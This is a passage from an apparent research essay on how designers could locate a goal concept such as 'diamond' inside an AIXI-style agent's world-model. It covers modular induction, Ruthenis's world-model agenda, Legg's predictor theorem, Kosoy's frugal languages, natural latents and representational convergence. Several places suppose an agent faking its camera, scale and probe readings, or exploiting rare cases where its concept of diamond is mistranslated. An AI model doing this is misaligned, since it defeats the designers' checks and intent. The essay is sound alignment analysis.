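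Prototypes can point to simpler prototypes in this way at any number of levels, and the top prototype is the whole grid. The learner tries every file in this format that reproduces the grid and keeps the smallest. A finite grid has finitely many such files, so the search doesn't need an infinitely powerful computer.

The researcher thinks this might work for still lifes, but the method finds only exact copies. There are four ways to attach a tail to a beehive, not counting rotations, and the learner would treat them as four unrelated patterns. It also couldn't form the category "spaceship", which covers anything that moves and then returns to its original shape. In a world made of atoms, it might discover molecules that occur in every oak, such as stretches of DNA, but not oak trees themselves, because no two oaks match atom for atom.

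### Why everything collapses into one prototype

The second attempt replaces exact copying with a looser kind of similarity. K(x) is again the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. A photograph x and its negative y may differ in every pixel, but K(x|y) is small because a short program can turn one into the other.

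Let P be the prototype of a category and I₁, I₂ and so on its instances. If c_i is the number of bits needed to record where instance i is, the category costs

$$K(P)+\sum_i\big(K(I_i\mid P)+c_i\big).$$

The term K(I_i|P) adds the bits needed to describe how a particular oak differs from the prototype. Without this term, the learner could treat the whole world as a single instance of some trivial prototype and get a total description length of almost zero.

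The learner adds up the description lengths of all its categories and looks for the lowest total. Unfortunately, the best solution is a single category with a single instance, where the prototype and the instance are both the entire world, W. The total is then K(W) + K(W|W) + c₁, which is close to K(W) because printing a copy of the input takes almost no code.

Dividing a model into categories can't make its description much shorter than the shortest single program, because a single program can contain the prototype and all the instructions for turning it into instances. Such a program is at most slightly longer than the separate pieces combined, and is often shorter because it can also use relationships between instances. Suppose an oak prototype takes 10,000 bits and each of 100 oaks takes another 1,030, for a total of 113,000 bits. Neighbouring trees compete for light, so the shape of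 one tree might save 50 bits in describing the next. A single program can use this to save about 5,000 bits, but separate descriptions can't, because they describe each tree using only the prototype.

The researcher tried many repairs, and none worked. The shortest program for the whole world may well be modular anyway, since calling the same function many times is an efficient way to compress. But a designer of W would still have to find the modules inside a program with no known format.

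### A hierarchy of small functions

The third attempt forces the learner to use small parts. A category is now a generating function Γ, which takes a string of bits and returns an arrangement of atoms. A function for oak leaves might return an average leaf when given no input, and more unusual leaves for longer inputs.

Using one function for all the instances also makes categories more focused. A short program can turn a detailed prototype of an apple into parts of a textbook about apples, so the second attempt might put apples and textbooks in one category. A single function that generated both would need extra code for paper and ink.

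Each function has to be shorter than some limit θ, but it can call any function below it in the hierarchy without paying for that function again. The top function, Γ_N, produces the whole world from an input of length ℓ. The learner minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}K(\Gamma_i\mid\Gamma_0,\dots,\Gamma_{i-1})+\ell_{\Gamma_N}(\text{world}),$$

and every term in the sum must be below θ. If θ is 1,000 bits and an oak takes 5,000, the learner has to build the oak from functions for leaves, bark and branches. The researcher compares this to the way people understand how an aeroplane flies. We can't follow the effect of the air on the whole plane at once, but we can if we first learn about lift and control surfaces. The researcher has no method for choosing θ.

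The limit applies to functions but not to their inputs, which leaves a loophole. If one function is an interpreter for a universal machine, its input can be a program of any length that generates the whole world. Such a program would be an emulation like those in a language of atoms.

To see when this loophole gives a shorter description, let H be the total length of the best readable hierarchy and c the length of the interpreter, both in bits. A single program can include all the functions in the hierarchy along with the top function's input, so K(W), the length of the shortest program for the world, is at most slightly more than H. Adding the interpreter brings the total to at most slightly more than H + c. If H is 10 million, c is 5,000 and a single program saves 1 per cent by sharing code across categories, the interpreter version is 95,000 bits shorter than the readable hierarchy. The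 readable hierarchy can never be shorter by much more than c bits, however large the world is.

If θ were small enough, no single function could contain an interpreter, but several functions that call each other could still form one. If θ were 100 bits, three functions might be enough to hold Tromp's 232-bit interpreter, and an ordinary concept such as an oak would be split into dozens of fragments.

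The researcher rejects limiting the length of the inputs, because some parts of the world may be too tangled to divide and would need long ones. The learner could reproduce the world only approximately, but then it might leave out something important. Requiring every function to return an arrangement of atoms would make an interpreter harder to build, though perhaps not impossible. It would also exclude useful general functions, such as one that rotates any object. The researcher thinks the most promising fix may be to restrict the functions to kinds of computation that are badly suited to building interpreters, but nobody has specified which kinds.

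The researcher now suspects that the way to get readable parts is to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing all of it. If so, the Game of Life may be a poor place to test the idea. We can predict a lot about a gas from its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules, but we can predict little from similar averages over a grid where changing one cell can change everything around it.

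### Measuring length in a language people can read

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) is more optimistic about compression. Ruthenis wants to build a standalone world-model, which would contain knowledge about the world but have no goals and take no actions. People would read it to learn, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or align AI systems. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Such a model would give W something to read, though he isn't trying to build a diamond maximiser.

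Ruthenis starts from the fact that people understand their own models of the world, even though they can keep only a few things in mind at once. They do this by understanding a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, so that each step is simple given the steps before it. He infers that the world has this kind of structure, and that the shortest lossless description would too, because it would store information shared by several parts just once, at a higher level.

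The description might still be in a language that nobody understands, so Ruthenis measures its length in a language people can already read, such as Python. The compression process can switch to a language better suited to the world, but the Python code that defines the new language counts toward the total length. He argues that the shortest definition would be a chain of simple steps.

Suppose the best language for physics is that of quantum mechanics. A Python program could define that language using numbers and lists, which Python already has. A few lines would define a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers, a few more would define a quantum state as a list of complex numbers, and others would give the rule by which the state changes. A reader who found an unfamiliar term could trace its definition back to ordinary Python, then work out its meaning from there.

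Ruthenis thinks this rules out a neural network as the new language, because the description would have to specify each of the network's parameters separately. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would add 16 billion bits to the description.

However, a compressed file can contain a short training procedure instead of a network's parameters. The program that unpacks the file decodes some of the data, trains a network on it, uses the network's predictions to decode the next part, and repeats. The training procedure and the network's early mistakes make the file longer, but the parameters don't. The shortest description of a large dataset might therefore be a learning algorithm that builds an unreadable network each time it runs.

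A short definition can also introduce a language that is hard to read. Combinatory logic needs only two rules, which a reader can learn in a few minutes, but a 10,000-symbol program written in it would be almost impossible to follow. So the model at the end of Ruthenis's chain can be hard to read even if every link in the chain is simple.

### What a flat interpreter cost buys

An interpreter has the same length whatever program it runs. In modular induction, this fixed length is small enough to leave the loophole open. Ruthenis counts the fixed length as an advantage. If the world has a best language for describing it, requiring the model to start from Python adds only the length of a translation between the two languages. That length is the same whether the model takes a million bits or a trillion, so he expects readability to add little to the model's length.

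The invariance theorem supports Ruthenis on length, but the short translation it guarantees is an interpreter followed by the original program, so an unreadable program stays unreadable. The theorem also doesn't cover running time, although Ruthenis describes the fixed overhead as computational. An interpreter slows down every step of the program it runs, so the extra time grows the longer the program runs.

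His case therefore depends on the claim that people can read the best language for describing the world once they have learned it. If they can, starting from Python helps them learn it and adds little to the description's length. Otherwise, the small fixed addition only makes it easy for compression to replace Python with a language people can't read.

Ruthenis divides the remaining work into three problems:

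- Abstraction-learning means finding the high-level object that a set of low-level variables forms, such as the cell that a set of molecules makes up. He thinks the theory for this is well developed.
- "Truesight" means recognising a known object when different variables make it up. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, moves from one set of cells to another.
- Dataset-assembly means dividing raw data into samples of the same kind of thing. In 2025 he had only preliminary ideas for this.

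These problems depend on each other, because the learner needs many samples of a thing to learn the abstraction and needs the abstraction to recognise the samples. Ruthenis nevertheless estimated that the whole programme would take three to five years, or a decade at worst.

### Is this program induction under another name?

Program induction is the search for a program that explains some data. A commenter who co-wrote a paper in the field thinks Ruthenis's plan would require a revolution in program induction, or even a complete solution to it.

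Ruthenis replies that any ambitious project looks impossible from the wrong field. Before cars, someone could have described travelling at 120 km/h as requiring a revolution in horse-breeding. He plans to use ideas from information theory, deep learning and research on abstraction instead of the existing tools of program induction. He thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because they searched by moving from one symbolic structure to a slightly better one, which is very inefficient. His process can use any method, as long as it ends with a symbolic structure.

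The commenter answers that researchers in program induction have used neural networks for years and have proposed hierarchical representations for decades, so neither idea gives Ruthenis an advantage. The commenter also asks which recent results Ruthenis plans to use, and whether research on abstraction has produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis doesn't want to describe his advantages in public and offers to reply privately. His answer about cars shows that a new approach could succeed where program induction has struggled, but the published plan doesn't include an algorithm that does.

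Other commenters doubt that a model of the world can be kept separate from agents. One argues that there is no limit to what a learner could find out, even about the wrinkles in shirts, so it needs goals to decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis answers that people can decide this when they choose the data. Another commenter points out that people shape most of the data we have, so a good compression has to model them. A modelled person might then realise they are in a simulation and try to influence the world outside. Ruthenis lists this among the main failures he has to prevent, and suggests using data about physics or biology that contain no agents. The commenter replies that people also decided which of those observations to record.

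### Do powerful predictors have to be complicated?

Another commenter doubts that a model can be both powerful and easy to interpret, and cites a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple computable algorithm could do what Solomonoff's incomputable predictor does. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem says that any computable predictor p able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more:

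$$K(p)\ge n-c,$$

where the constant c doesn't depend on p or n.

The proof, like Putnam's argument about computable predictors, uses a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. A program for this sequence consists of p and a few instructions for running it and reversing its predictions, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p. If c is 100 bits, for example, every 10,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 10,100 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor must be about a million bits long. Legg notes that the same argument works for measures of complexity that include running time or memory.

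Ruthenis replies that something with high Kolmogorov complexity can still divide into separate parts. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still find the article they need.

He is right that the theorem limits length and not readability. It also applies to the learner more than to the finished model. A predictor that has to learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity must be long, but Legg shows that for any single computable sequence there is a predictor only slightly more complex than the sequence. A model of our world has to predict only our world. Some very simple predictors can learn sequences much more complex than themselves. For example, one that always predicts 0 eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning.

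But the theorem gives no reason to expect a long predictor to resemble Wikipedia. Legg proves that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Nearly all of its length is a stored number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print endless sequences. To predict, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough output, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. This design can be explained in a paragraph, but when the predictor predicts a world with diamonds in it, the diamonds are represented inside whichever program it is following.

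The commenter also raises the practical objection that even if readability requires little extra computation, building readable systems may take so much human labour that ordinary networks will always be ahead. Ruthenis expects to automate everything except reading the finished model. The commenter doubts that anyone could automate so much without first automating AI research, in which case the plan might be useful to AIs doing AI research, but not to human researchers.

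### Code that is too short to read

In code golf, programmers compete to write a program in as few characters as possible. The winning programs are usually very hard to follow. Ruthenis expects his compression process to produce some code like this, but he considers it an annoyance that practical adjustments could reduce.

The problem may be more serious than that, because minimising a program's length is code golf by definition. Suppose the rules for how light bends in a diamond and how sound travels through a wall share some arithmetic. A programmer who wanted to be understood would write two functions. The shortest program would merge them into one function with a switch, so a reader looking for the code that handles light in a diamond would find it mixed with code for sound in walls.

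An interpreter adds a fixed number of bits whatever the size of the model, while the extra length of clear code grows with the model. If clear code is only 1 per cent longer than the shortest code, the clear version of a billion-bit model is 10 million bits longer. An adjustment that favours clear code would have to outweigh this difference, and it would need a definition of clarity that the process couldn't satisfy in some unintended way. The limit θ in modular induction defined clarity by requiring every function to be small, but an interpreter could meet that requirement without making the model clear.

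### Languages that make planning affordable

Modular induction was meant to use functions that could describe objects but couldn't easily form an interpreter. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has been looking for languages with limited power for a different reason. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and begins with the weaknesses of AIXI. One is that AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which may run for any length of time or never finish. She suggests that adding a time limit doesn't work well, perhaps because the limit has nothing to do with how programs are built from parts.

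The usual alternative describes the environment as a list of states, with the probability of moving from each state to the others after each action. An agent can plan efficiently if the list is short. But a world of 100 objects with 10 possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so the list would be far too long. Kosoy wants a "frugal compositional language", which would describe the objects separately and let the agent plan without listing all their combinations.

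She sets four requirements for a prior over hypotheses in such a language, and none of them is readability. The prior has to give simpler hypotheses more weight and be rich enough for realistic models of the world. An agent must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, for example polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis and the history. The agent must also be able to learn efficiently which hypothesis is true, at least in environments where no mistake is permanent.

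One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two ways of building larger environments from smaller ones. The first combines parts that don't affect each other. If a kitchen and a garden have 1,000 states each, the language describes 2,000 states instead of the million combinations. The second arranges processes on different time scales into a hierarchy. An agent can find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the description's length. But many real objects do affect each other, and Kosoy lists adding more operations as future work.

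String machines are another, more expressive candidate. They build automata (machines with a finite number of states) from diagrams of boxes joined by wires. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) explain that existing algorithms for learning automata take longer the more states there are, even when the automaton has a short description. For example, one sentence can describe a machine that reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the twentieth symbol from the end was a 1. But the machine has to remember the last 20 symbols, so it needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Cataltepe and Kosoy's language is meant to describe such machines briefly and to limit running time within the language itself.

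One version of string machines can build any Turing machine, but Kosoy says there are natural ways to reduce its power. Modular induction lacked this kind of restriction. If a language can't express an interpreter, a learner can't encode the whole world in an interpreter's input. But such a language also excludes some computable environments, so it loses part of AIXI's generality. In a later review of her agenda, Kosoy wrote that the problem of finding a frugal language was "still very much open", though she had some interesting preliminary results.

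A language can be built from parts that people wouldn't choose. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino et al., 2025) defines a representation as compositional if it can express a lot and can be described as a simple function of its parts. The recoded lamp network could fit this definition even though none of its variables stands for the diamond.

Kosoy treats goals about unobserved things as a separate problem. In her proposal for hidden rewards, the designers first write an ontology, which is an incomplete model with states the agent can't observe directly and rules that limit how those states change. The reward depends on these states. A hypothesis can have any states of its own, but it must include a translation from them into the ontology's states, and the translation must obey the ontology's rules.

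In the closed-box example, the ontology might include rules that the diamond is present when the camera shows it, stays while the agent waits, and is gone after the agent presses the button. The inverted program can satisfy these rules if a 0 in cell 7 is translated as "diamond". The vanishing program's 0 can't be translated as "no diamond" while the agent waits, because the rules require the diamond to still be there. The lookup table doesn't record the agent's actions, so it has no valid translation unless someone adds a log of them.

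Kosoy also asks that the ontology be "undogmatic", meaning that every environment the agent could observe has at least one hypothesis with a valid translation. This resembles the requirement that a transparent prior explain every computable sequence of observations. She found it hard to combine with efficient learning and with a goal that doesn't reduce to a goal about observations, but later described a way to construct many examples, including some with finitely many states. In these examples, the translation supplies the relevant state, so the agent doesn't need to read a hypothesis to know its reward. For diamonds, the designers would still have to write rules strict enough that only diamond could satisfy them, but loose enough to remain true if physicists discover something beneath quarks.

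## Can shared concepts be found without restricting the hypotheses?

The designers could also leave AIXI's hypotheses unrestricted, which would keep the predictor fully general, and look for information shared by the programs that fit the observations. A comment under *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* proposes this for the concept of a strawberry. The concept has to keep working when the agent adopts new physics, such as quantum field theory, so the commenter infers that it must be present in many of those programs. The designers could therefore ignore anything specific to one program. The commenter concedes that this is only part of a solution.

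In the closed-box example, the search could miss the diamond because programs that don't represent it probably have nearly all the weight. Programs that do share information may still store it in different formats, so the designers need a definition of "the same information" that doesn't depend on format. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed one.

### Two conditions on a hidden variable

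Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. The agents may explain them with different latents, which is another name for hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. The answer is that Λ must be a natural latent, which meets two conditions:

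- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can recover Λ when any one part is left out. It differs from the stronger form only when there are more than two parts.

Temperature is an example. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium give almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one portion barely helps us predict those in the other.

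Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two batches, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the coin drawn. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips of a given coin are independent. Redundancy holds only approximately, because one batch doesn't identify the coin with certainty. The error is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about the coin, in bits, after we see one batch. Before any flips, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

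Now let M be any other latent, such as Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

$$H(\Lambda\mid M)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ, and ε_med is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know M. If M explains the connection between the batches completely, ε_med is 0, which gives these limits:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch (bits) | Most uncertainty that M can leave (bits) |
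|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |

Bob might describe the coin by the distribution of metal inside it and never think of it as one of two types. With ten flips in each batch, his description must still determine the type almost completely, because M must account for everything the two batches have in common, and each batch reveals the type.

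No weaker condition on Λ would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent would also have to be a function of X₂ alone. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Bob's model doesn't need a separate variable for Λ. In the recoded lamp network, no variable stands for the diamond, but the light and the new variable E together determine whether the diamond is there. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

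### How small the errors have to be

Natural latents are almost always approximate. Suppose every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, as when two instruments both sometimes fail. If redundancy held exactly, some function of X₁ would always equal some function of X₂. We could then change X₁ to any other value with X₂ fixed, and Λ would stay the same. So Λ would be constant, and a constant can mediate between X₁ and X₂ only if they are independent.

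The error also depends on how sharp the concept is. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It is flipped 1,000 times in each of two batches, and the latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, far more than ten flips leave in the two-coin example. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which the two batches often disagree. By the theorem, the coin's true bias determines the latent to within about 0.12 bits.

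All these errors are averages. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that "approximately determined" means only that the remaining entropy is close to zero. In the two-coin example with ten flips, about 0.15 per cent of batches contain five heads and five tails, which gives no information about the coin. These batches are too rare to affect the average much, but an agent that could influence the flips might have a reason to produce them. Similarly, a diamond maximiser could look for the rare situations in which the translation of "diamond" is wrong.

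Some latents can't meet the redundancy condition because they contain too much detail. For example, no finite number of flips reveals a coin's exact bias. A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that once we know either batch, the other gives almost no further information about Λ. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", describes how to find these fairly easily in data by looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

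That post also included a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one of the stricter kind, but one step was wrong. In August 2026, Lorell published a computer-checked proof for two observables. If the errors of the stochastic latent add up to e, some function of the observables meets the strict conditions with a total error of at most 1,771e. Others soon reduced the constant to 96. If e is 0.001 bits, the original bound is about 1.8 bits, which is too large to guarantee anything useful about a yes-or-no question, while the improved bound is about 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2.

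### What the theorem implies about AIXI's programs

Two programs that print the same percepts agree on observables, and the theorem doesn't require them to work the same way. But the theorem does need some uncertainty for a latent to explain. Each of AIXI's programs is deterministic, so it predicts a single sequence of percepts once we fix the actions. We can introduce uncertainty by treating the actions as random.

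Suppose the lid of the box reopens at step 100. Before step 50, the agent either waits or presses the button that burns the diamond, with equal probability. Let X₁ be the record of its actions and X₂ the image at step 100, which shows either a diamond or ashes. Whether the diamond survived is a natural latent, because we can determine it from either the actions or the image alone, and it accounts for all the correlation between them.

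By step 50, a program's memory contains everything it will use to predict the image, if we count any actions it has received but not yet processed. The contents of its memory are therefore a mediator. By the theorem, in every program that predicts the image correctly, these contents determine whether the diamond survived. A program might store this information as a digit, a list of atoms or something nobody could recognise.

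However, the same information also determines the answers to other questions. In this example, "the diamond survived" and "the agent never pressed the button" are true in exactly the same cases, so they are the same latent. A program could contain only a record of the button and a rule for choosing the final image. To separate the two statements, the designers would need cases where only one is true, such as a thief taking the diamond while the agent waits.

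The redundancy condition creates a bigger problem for a goal about the world. If X₁ and X₂ are parts of the agent's history, any natural latent over them is nearly a function of that history. A goal defined by the latent is then a utility over histories, and the agent can pursue it by faking the percepts. The designers could install a scale and a heat probe alongside the camera and require all three readings to match. A mismatch could then warn them of a plan that fakes only the camera's readings. But a plan that fakes all three would still give the latent the value the agent seeks.

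The designers could instead let X₁ and X₂ be two halves of a stone. Either half is enough to identify the stone as diamond, and once we know that, the atomic vibrations in one half are probably of little use for predicting those in the other. "Diamond" is then likely to be an approximate natural latent over the halves, and a picture of a diamond would not qualify because it has no carbon lattice. But the theorem requires both models to contain the two halves and make the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell call it crucial that the agents agree on how to divide the world into observables. AIXI's programs only have to agree on percepts, so the designers would first have to find the two halves on each work tape, which is the original problem of ontology identification.

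The goal also depends on the total amount of diamond, which isn't redundant because examining one stone tells us little about how many others exist. The designers would have to find a separate latent for each stone and then add up the amounts.

### A diamond that leaves no trace

In the original example, the lid never reopens, so if X₂ consists of images of the closed lid, it contains no information about whether the agent burned the diamond. The redundancy error is then a full bit when waiting and pressing are equally likely.

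The second half of the theorem shows that a better definition of "diamond" wouldn't help. The lookup table predicts every image of the lid without recording the agent's actions. Since one acceptable model doesn't determine whether the diamond exists, Alice can't get a guarantee that covers every acceptable model. The same applies to a diamond buried on the far side of the Moon if nothing the agent observes will ever depend on it.

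A program with realistic physics might still represent the hidden diamond, because making it vanish would take an extra rule. But the theorem allows a program that stops simulating anything that can no longer affect the percepts.

### Finding the shared part of a short description

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) adapts natural latents to ideal predictors that look for the shortest descriptions of their data. This version uses no probabilities, so it can handle deterministic programs. In the post's thought experiment, a customer and a bartender are both ideal predictors. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The bartender points to a picture of the same kind of drink to check, and the customer gets what they expected. The problem is to explain how they can agree on the category after so few examples.

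Suppose each of two drinks takes a million bits to describe on its own, and the descriptions have 10,000 of those bits in common. Describing the drinks separately takes 2,000,000 bits, while storing the common part, Λ, only once reduces the total to 1,990,000. If we moved 1,000 bits out of Λ, we would have to repeat them for each drink, and the joint description would be 1,000 bits too long. The mediation condition rules this out. If we instead added 1,000 bits to Λ about a scratch on the first glass, the joint description would stay the same length, but a description of the second drink using Λ would be 1,000 bits too long. The redundancy condition rules this out.

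If two strings satisfy the conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. So if the customer and the bartender each find such a string, they have nearly the same concept of the drink. The post extends this to several kinds of drink by grouping drinks that share information. The grouping is unique if drinks of different kinds have nothing in common beyond the background knowledge both predictors already have.

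AIXI gives short programs the most weight, so it fits the requirement of a nearly shortest description. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The post assumes that the customer and bartender use the same universal machine and have already divided the world into individual drinks that both can see. It calls this last assumption its "most egregious simplification". AIXI receives a stream of images with no such divisions. The post also does not guarantee that natural latents exist for a given set of objects.

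If the designers' descriptions use a different machine from AIXI's, translating between the machines adds to the errors. If the translation needs a 5,000-bit interpreter, the theorem might guarantee nothing about a concept that takes only 2,000 bits to describe. A shortest program may also mix Λ with unrelated code, as winning programs in code golf do.

Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a related theory that covers concepts at several levels at once. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model could have one hidden variable for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group. Condensation scores a model by how little unnecessary information its hidden variables contain for each subset of the points. If two models have perfect scores, any concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the corresponding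 concepts in the other. But a perfect score requires each point alone to determine all the hidden variables above it. A hidden diamond doesn't meet this requirement, for the same reason that it isn't a natural latent.

### When predictions agree only approximately

The theorem about Alice and Bob allows errors in the two conditions but assumes that the agents make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how the result can fail when their predictions are only close.

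Alice and Bob disagree about a communication channel that takes in a message of a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is nearly certain that it is random and independent of the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. That is how much evidence it would take to move one of them to the other's view.

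For Alice, the message is a natural latent, because it appears at both ends of the channel. For Bob, the two ends have almost nothing in common, so an empty latent is enough. Each latent meets the conditions with an error of less than a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

The post offers a partial fix, which is to build a latent by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but what can be inferred about the channel from Alice's latent now differs from what can be inferred from Bob's by only about 100 bits on average. The post also proves a general limit on this second difference, but the limit grows with the number of observables.

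Several commenters doubt that the example shows a flaw. A short report of a decisive experiment can change how scientists think about the whole brain, so we might expect a small amount of evidence to change an agent's concepts. One commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep the two theories of the channel separate and find a latent for each, instead of looking for one that covers the mixture. AIXI already keeps its programs separate. But if each program has its own latents, the designers don't get the single concept they were looking for, which all the good hypotheses would share.

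For a diamond maximiser, 50 bits is a small difference, because programs that fit the same observations can differ in length by much more. The designers' model would also never match AIXI's predictions exactly, so before relying on a translation they would need a version of the theorem that still holds when the models disagree about the observables.

### Do trained networks converge on the same concepts?

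These theorems give conditions under which different models must share a concept. A commenter on the modular induction proposal argues that trained neural networks already share many concepts in practice. On this view, designers should let a system learn in whatever way works best and then find the concept of diamond inside it. Prediction is closely related to compression, so two systems that compress the same world well should end up with similar categories. The commenter cites the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs and training data develop increasingly similar internal representations as they improve.

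Researchers have found many recognisable structures in neural networks. Goodfire, a company that studies how these networks work internally, lists examples in a 2026 overview. Some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops, and years in history as smooth curves. Image models arrange colours on surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness. A model trained on DNA represents the tree of life as a complicated curved surface.

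A comparison of scientific models is closer to the diamond problem. Some of the networks read a molecule as a string of characters, others as a graph or as atoms in three-dimensional space. They represented small molecules in very similar ways, even when their training data differed. Networks that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate. Ramidi and Scharp argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that the structure of meaning is likewise the same across different kinds of data.

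The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers compare networks. One common method takes a sample of inputs and checks whether two networks place the same inputs close together. If seven of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a diamond in one network are also among the ten nearest in the other, that picture scores 0.7. Two networks could score highly on ordinary photographs and still differ in how they treat a perfect fake. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that much of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis concerns which inputs and which representations to compare. Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the hypothesis, says half the field considers it obvious and the other half considers it obviously wrong.

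A high score also doesn't show that each concept has its own place in the network. One network that Liu and colleagues tested contained nearly all the information about the true state but mixed the concepts together. The universal mappings of Sutter and colleagues show that a flexible enough search can seem to find an algorithm even in a random network.

Editing experiments suggest that networks may not store all their information about a thing in one place. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Editing a fact about cheese also didn't change the model's answers about particular cheeses. The post still predicts that more capable systems will keep their information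 in one consistent format, because their planning would need to draw on all of it. If so, researchers who worked out the format could read the whole model at once.

Networks may develop the same concepts because people train them under similar pressures in similar environments. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares this to how sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. The concepts could change if the architecture or training changed. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also accepts that a network's concepts could in principle be completely different from ours, although its author doesn't expect this.

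We also couldn't tell from convergence which shared concept to use as the goal. "Looks like a diamond to a camera" is also a useful concept that many networks might learn.

AIXI lacks many of the pressures that might make trained networks converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents should be common in systems that have to pass information through a narrow channel, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected. A network has a fixed number of neurons in each layer, so it often has to summarise. AIXI's programs can use unlimited memory without being given less weight, so they can simulate every particle without ever forming a summary such as temperature. Even if every trained network represented diamonds in the same way, AIXI's hypothesis space would still include programs that don't.

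## How would a goal be found in a readable model and kept when the model changes?

Suppose the designers have a transparent prior, and the agent's best hypothesis divides the world into categories in a format they know. One of the categories is diamond, which Yudkowsky, on Arbital, imagines turning out to be Category #823,034. The designers can't write that number into W beforehand, because it depends on what the agent has observed and may change whenever the agent revises its model. W therefore needs a procedure that finds the category and can find it again later.

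### Matching a description

Pointing at the causes of diamond pictures is one such procedure. Arbital also suggests searching the model for whatever fits a description of a carbon atom in diamond. The description would specify six parts of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, with parts of the first kind shared with four similar objects arranged around it in a tetrahedron. These parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't name them, so it works however the agent numbers its categories.

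To write this search, the designers must know how the format expresses that one thing is part of another, or that two things are close together or of the same kind. They must also guess roughly how a learned model would represent carbon. If the model treated the six electrons as a single cloud of charge, a search for six separate parts would find nothing.

The wording of the description matters too. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon atoms are carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. The search counts an atom only if it and its four neighbours each have six neutrons, so it would miss about 5 per cent of the atoms in a natural diamond. It would find these atoms if the designers dropped the requirement about neutrons. If they also dropped the requirement for six protons, it would count silicon crystals too, because their atoms have the same tetrahedral arrangement.

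Diamond suits this method unusually well because it has the same small structure throughout. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, a continuation of Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, points out that "a dog" has no fixed number of cells. "An animal" is even harder to describe by its parts, since some animals have no eyes and different animals' nervous systems may work in completely different ways. Such a description would have to list every variety.

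Hibbard described his agent's goal as "the environment variable that is not observed", which would fail if the learned model had two such variables. He also expected the match between description and model to change in agents that keep learning, as he thought it does in people.

### From atoms to nuclei

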